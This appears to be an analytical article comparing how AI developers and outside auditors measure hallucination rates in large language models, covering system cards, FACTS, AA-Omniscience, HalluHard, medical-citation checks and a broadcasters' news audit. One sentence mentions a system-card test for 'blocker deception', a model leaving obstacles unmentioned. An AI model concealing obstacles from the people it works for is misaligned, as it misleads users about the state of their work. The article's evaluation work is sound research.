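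This problem is more likely to affect the second measure than the first. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. In some conversations, the model probably avoided the reported error but made a different one. A simulation based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations also suggested a modest change, with 10% fewer cases in which the model concealed its uncertainty.

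OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat errors that had been reported. The gains were largest when the model had very little time to reason. This matters because most ChatGPT use runs at the lowest reasoning settings, as OpenAI noted in August.

OpenAI again used user-flagged conversations to test for hallucinations in two more reports that autumn, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. It also advertised factuality as one of the strengths of the smaller GPT-6 models in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*.

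Factuality was less prominent in OpenAI's November announcement of GPT-6.2, which has sections on professional work, coding, computer use and cybersecurity, but none on factuality. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test for "blocker deception", which concerns unmentioned obstacles rather than false facts.

OpenAI's results therefore form at least three separate series:

1. ordinary ChatGPT questions, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, with a probable change of test in between
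2. LongFact and FActScore questions in both settings, for GPT-5 and the models before it
3. difficult and user-flagged conversations, from GPT-5.3 Instant onward

Comparing two models within one report is usually informative, but the difference between the 4.5% from August 2025 and a 2026 rate on user-flagged conversations would mostly reflect harder questions.

### Different tests at Anthropic and Google

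Anthropic's reports focus more on short questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on a question set called 100Q-Hard. Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5.2, answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and gave uncertain responses to 12.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly, and Sonnet 4.6 answered 39.2% correctly.

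If all of Mythos Preview's other answers were wrong, it answered 27% of the questions incorrectly, or 31% of those it attempted. Neither figure can be compared with gpt-5-thinking's 40% on SimpleQA, because the questions are different. Mythos Preview also got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of SimpleQA, but OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the original.

The same summary describes a test in 12 languages, with facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. A model trained on a fact in one language may fail to recall it in another. OpenAI's descriptions of its hallucination tests don't mention separate results by language, so Google's test adds useful information for people who use models in languages other than English.

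Short questions show more clearly what a model knows and how often it abstains. OpenAI reported SimpleQA results for GPT-5 but left them out of the hallucination sections of its later system cards. OpenAI's hallucination rates on user-flagged conversations can fall because a model knows more, searches better or makes fewer definite claims, and the rates alone don't show which. Anthropic's short questions don't show how many errors to expect in a long answer.

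*The FACTS Leaderboard*, by Google's researchers, tests answers from memory and answers from web search separately. Every model in the search test uses the same search tool, which makes the results easier to compare between companies than OpenAI's, where each model uses whatever browsing system OpenAI gives it. However, the test leaves out part of what users experience, because a company's own search system affects how accurate its product is.

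The written descriptions of these tests differ in how much they disclose.

| Test | Browsing setting | Grader | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ChatGPT questions | On | Unnamed model with web access | 75% agreement |
| GPT-5, LongFact and FActScore | On and off | o3, with published prompts | Not reported |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, both sets | On and off | Not described | Not reported |
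| GPT-5.6 in August, three sets | Not described | Unnamed model with web access | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, user-flagged conversations | Not described | Not described | Not reported |
| FACTS, search test | On, same tool for all models | A Gemini model with stored answers | Not reported |

OpenAI's description of its hallucination tests became less detailed as its models improved. The GPT-5 card included the full instructions for one grader, so an outsider could repeat that test with a different grader or check the original grader's verdicts by hand. Outsiders can't do this with user-flagged conversations, which are private even after OpenAI removes identifying details. OpenAI could still publish the browsing setting, the number of claims per answer, the abstention rate and a new comparison of its grader with human graders without revealing what any user wrote.

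## Outside benchmarks and audits of released systems

OpenAI reported that, with browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims about law were wrong. The same model, also with web search, hallucinated in more than a third of its claims about legal questions on *HalluHard*, a test by Swiss and German researchers. Outside measurements often differ this much from developers' own, and the first thing to check is what each counts as an error.

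### Google's FACTS suite

FACTS is only partly an outside measurement because Google built it, though Google also uses it to test rivals' models. Google's researchers chose the questions and the graders. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform, runs the tests and keeps half of the questions private, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). One of the four FACTS tests covers answers from memory, and another covers answers from web search.

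The memory test has 2,104 short questions on subjects that many users ask about, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models all got wrong without search, and three people checked each stored answer on the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each reply three times.

The search test has 1,884 questions, most of which take several lookups. One asks when European regulators gave a special status to a drug, by month, and identifies the drug only by its number in a database. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave. Three people confirmed that each stored answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the replies.

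The choice of questions could help or hurt Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the stored answers for the memory test, so questions it misinterpreted were less likely to end up in the test. But the search test leaves out every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory, and that model came last of 15 models.

The table shows results from December 2025. The rate of wrong answers is calculated from the other two rates, so it includes a few replies that the grader couldn't classify.

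| | Memory test, right / wrong / declined | Search test, right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 / 22 / 1% | 84 / 12 / 4% |
| GPT-5 | 56 / 31 / 13% | 78 / 13 / 9% |
| o3 | 57 / 41 / 2% | 75 / 18 / 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 / 55 / 14% | 73 / 10 / 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 / 16 / 68% | 68 / 10 / 22% |

Google ranks models by accuracy, which gives no credit for declining to answer. Gemini 3 Pro led both tests on that measure, but GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong answers on both because it declined far more often. By March 2026, the top scores had risen slightly. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 85.6% on search and 78.9% on memory.

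The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure how much search helps. But search seems to narrow the differences between models, since the accuracy of the 15 models spanned about 61 percentage points on the memory test and 24 on the search test.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis tests models but doesn't develop them. Its benchmark measures answers from memory only. An automated agent wrote the first version's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partly correct. Artificial Analysis instructs models to answer only if they are confident and tells them that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader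 because its grades matched human grades better than those of three other models, including GPT-5.

The benchmark's hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

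The largest recent change came with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for Astra, both at maximum effort, and a 4-percentage-point rise in accuracy. If accuracy rose from 56% to 60%, for example, wrong answers fell from about 40 to 20 per 100 questions. At any starting accuracy, the number of wrong answers must have fallen by roughly 45% or more. Most of that drop came from Astra declining to answer or giving partial answers more often, since it answered only 4 more questions in 100 correctly.

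A change of grader doesn't explain the drop, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had moved all its published scores to a new grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, a month earlier. Luna is also an OpenAI model, but it compares replies with stored answers, and any bias toward related models would probably have raised the score of Sol, which is more closely related to Luna, at least as much as Astra's.

In October 2026, the company replaced the questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and excludes those that had become too easy or that the company had published. Its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrong. The benchmark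 defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which is about 57% for Fable (12 out of 21).

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly. Fable is the better choice for someone who wants the most answers, and Carbon for someone who must avoid false ones. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model can get a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly, as long as it declines to answer most of the others.

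Artificial Analysis tested whether models had memorized published questions by comparing their net scores on public and private ones. Across 86 models, the scores differed by only 0.2 points on average. The benchmark also counts toward the company's widely quoted Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. Kalai and colleagues had recommended a similar change, in which mainstream tests would give credit for abstention.

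### HalluHard

AA-Omniscience uses single short questions, whereas *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in conversations. These start from 950 questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

The grader, which runs on GPT-5 mini, checks up to five claims from each answer on the first three subjects. It looks for the cited source and can read the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, or if the model described the source wrongly. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A true claim with the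 wrong source also counts as a hallucination.

For programming, the grader checks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that contain at least one. The grader was compared with human annotators on only ten answers, all to research questions.

The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both ways. Both are now several generations old.

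| | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 34% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| Research papers | 75% | 53% | 84% | 30% |
| Medical guidelines | 74% | 49% | 86% | 29% |
| Programming | 32% | 16% | 26% | 29% |

Without search, Opus's rate ranged from 26% to 86% across subjects, but with search it was close to 30% on all of them. Search seems to have removed most of the errors caused by missing knowledge and left another kind that depends little on the subject.

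On subjects that required citations, models hallucinated more as the conversation went on. Their earlier answers stayed in context, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later answers. In programming, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation because the follow-up questions were narrower.

In a separate set of 350 short questions, some were about invented artworks and papers and others were about real but obscure ones. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more when it was real. This fits Anthropic's finding that recognizing a name can switch off a model's default of declining.

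### Medical citations

*HalluHard* groups together two citation faults, citing a source that doesn't exist and citing one that doesn't support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats these as separate questions and adds a third, whether the source is good enough for the reader's purpose.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the second question in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, using a tool called SourceCheckup. It generates medical questions, splits a model's answers into statements and has a language model check each statement against the sources cited for it. An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), tested five models on 1,200 questions. It used GPT-4 as the grader, which agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Even when GPT-4 could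 search the web to answer the questions, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

These figures don't show how much of the medical advice was wrong, since an unsupported statement can still be true.

### News answers

The largest audit of news answers used journalists as graders instead of a language model. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, the BBC and other public broadcasters put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The study involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. The journalists rated accuracy and sourcing separately, and AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* lists the main results:

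- 45% of answers had at least one significant issue.
- 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions.
- 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

At least 25% of answers had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem, so the 45% with significant issues is not a hallucination rate. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing. The raters worked for broadcasters, which are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their news, so a neutral panel might have been less strict.

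The broadcasters hoped to continue the study on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In July 2026, news coverage still cited the October 2025 figures, as in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, which can subtly legitimize conspiracy theories. A count of false claims would miss these faults. British fact-checkers have also begun a series on chatbots, starting with Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

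### Literature questions with and without the web

When GPT-5 came out, Akari Asai of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tested it for *Nature* on ScholarQA-CS, a set of open-ended computer-science questions that call for a literature review. In the results, reprinted by Human Progress, GPT-5 with web access scored 55% for correctness, compared with 54% for human experts and 57% for OpenScholar, a system from Asai's own institute. The correctness score partly reflects how well citations support the answer.

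Without web access, GPT-5 invented or garbled 39% of its citations, half as many as GPT-4o. The 55% and the 39% measure different things, so they don't show how much web access improved GPT-5's answers. The experts scored no better than 55%, so that score doesn't mean that 45% of the claims were false.

In OpenAI's LongFact tests without browsing, GPT-5 showed no clear gain over GPT-4o. It did clearly improve at recalling citations, which are much harder to recall than the facts a model chooses for a LongFact answer.

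### How much web access helps

Only a few outside results compare the same model on the same questions with and without the web. The table also includes results from SimpleQA. GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory in OpenAI's test, and *HalluHard* cites a figure of 95.1% with search. The *HalluHard* rows cover its questions on research papers.

| Error | Model | Without web | With web | Reduction |
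|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question not answered correctly | GPT-5 Thinking | 45% | 5% | 89% |
| Source missing or wrongly described | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 6% | 77% |
| Source missing or wrongly described | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 7% | 82% |
| Source doesn't support the claim | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 74% | 52% | 30% |
| Source doesn't support the claim | Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 65% |

Web access removes most errors when a single lookup supplies the missing fact. For Etelka Morvay's birth year, one page that gives it is enough. A paper's title and authors appear on many pages and often in the search results themselves. In OpenAI's own tests, browsing helped much more with biographies than with broad concepts, which fits this pattern.

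Checking what a paper found is harder, because the details may appear only in its full text. The tested models couldn't open PDFs directly from the links they found, so they sometimes cited a real paper for a result they hadn't read. Even with the full text, a model can misread a table or attach a claim to the wrong source, and more searching doesn't fix that. Such errors would also explain why sourcing problems were more common than accuracy problems in the broadcasters' audit, although all four assistants could search the web.

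The difference between the two models may come partly from what they cite. *HalluHard* reports that Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT cited more research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to open and summarize correctly, but a researcher might still prefer the papers.

Search barely changed GPT-5.2's rate on law, which went from 34% to 36%. Perhaps the model already knew the well-established rules that many of these questions depend on, and its remaining errors were in describing particular cases.

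### Agreement and conflict with developers' results

Outside tests support OpenAI's account that GPT-5 became more cautious without learning many new facts. On Google's memory test, GPT-5 answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o3 but gave 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA results were similar. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

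The broadcasters' 20% is better compared with OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o than with its figure for GPT-5, because the broadcasters collected their answers in May and June 2025, before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI found a major error in 20.6% of answers from GPT-4o, the model that GPT-5 replaced, and in 4.8% of answers from GPT-5 with browsing on. The close match between 20% and 20.6% is partly luck, because the audit averaged four companies' assistants and covered only news.

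GPT-5's hallucination rate is 81% on AA-Omniscience, while OpenAI published a rate of 40% for SimpleQA. The gap comes from different definitions, since the SimpleQA rate would be 89% under Artificial Analysis's definition. The rate on AA-Omniscience may be lower than 89% partly because the prompt tells the model to abstain when unsure.

Reasoning settings may explain why outside tests disagree about GPT-5.1. It scored 13 points below GPT-5 on Google's memory test and 15 points below on the search test, yet Jackson and colleagues placed it among the models with both high knowledge and high reliability. Artificial Analysis lists a model's different reasoning settings separately, while Google's table has a single entry for GPT-5.1, which may have been tested with less reasoning.

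The gap between OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 and those from *HalluHard* is harder to explain. With web access, OpenAI found errors in fewer than 1% of claims in academic essays, while *HalluHard* found hallucinations in 53% of claims about research papers. Much of the gap must come from different definitions of an error. If a claim is true but the cited page doesn't support it, OpenAI's grader should accept it if it finds the fact anywhere on the web, whereas *HalluHard*'s should reject it.

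But the different definitions can't explain the whole gap. In 6% of the claims about research papers, the source didn't exist or the model described it wrongly, which is normally a false statement by either standard. That rate alone is more than six times OpenAI's. The questions were also harder. Half of them came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and the model had to name a source for each factual claim, so it couldn't limit its answers to facts it reliably gets right. OpenAI used typical ChatGPT questions, many of which can be answered without such detail. Running both graders on the same answers would show how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the questions.
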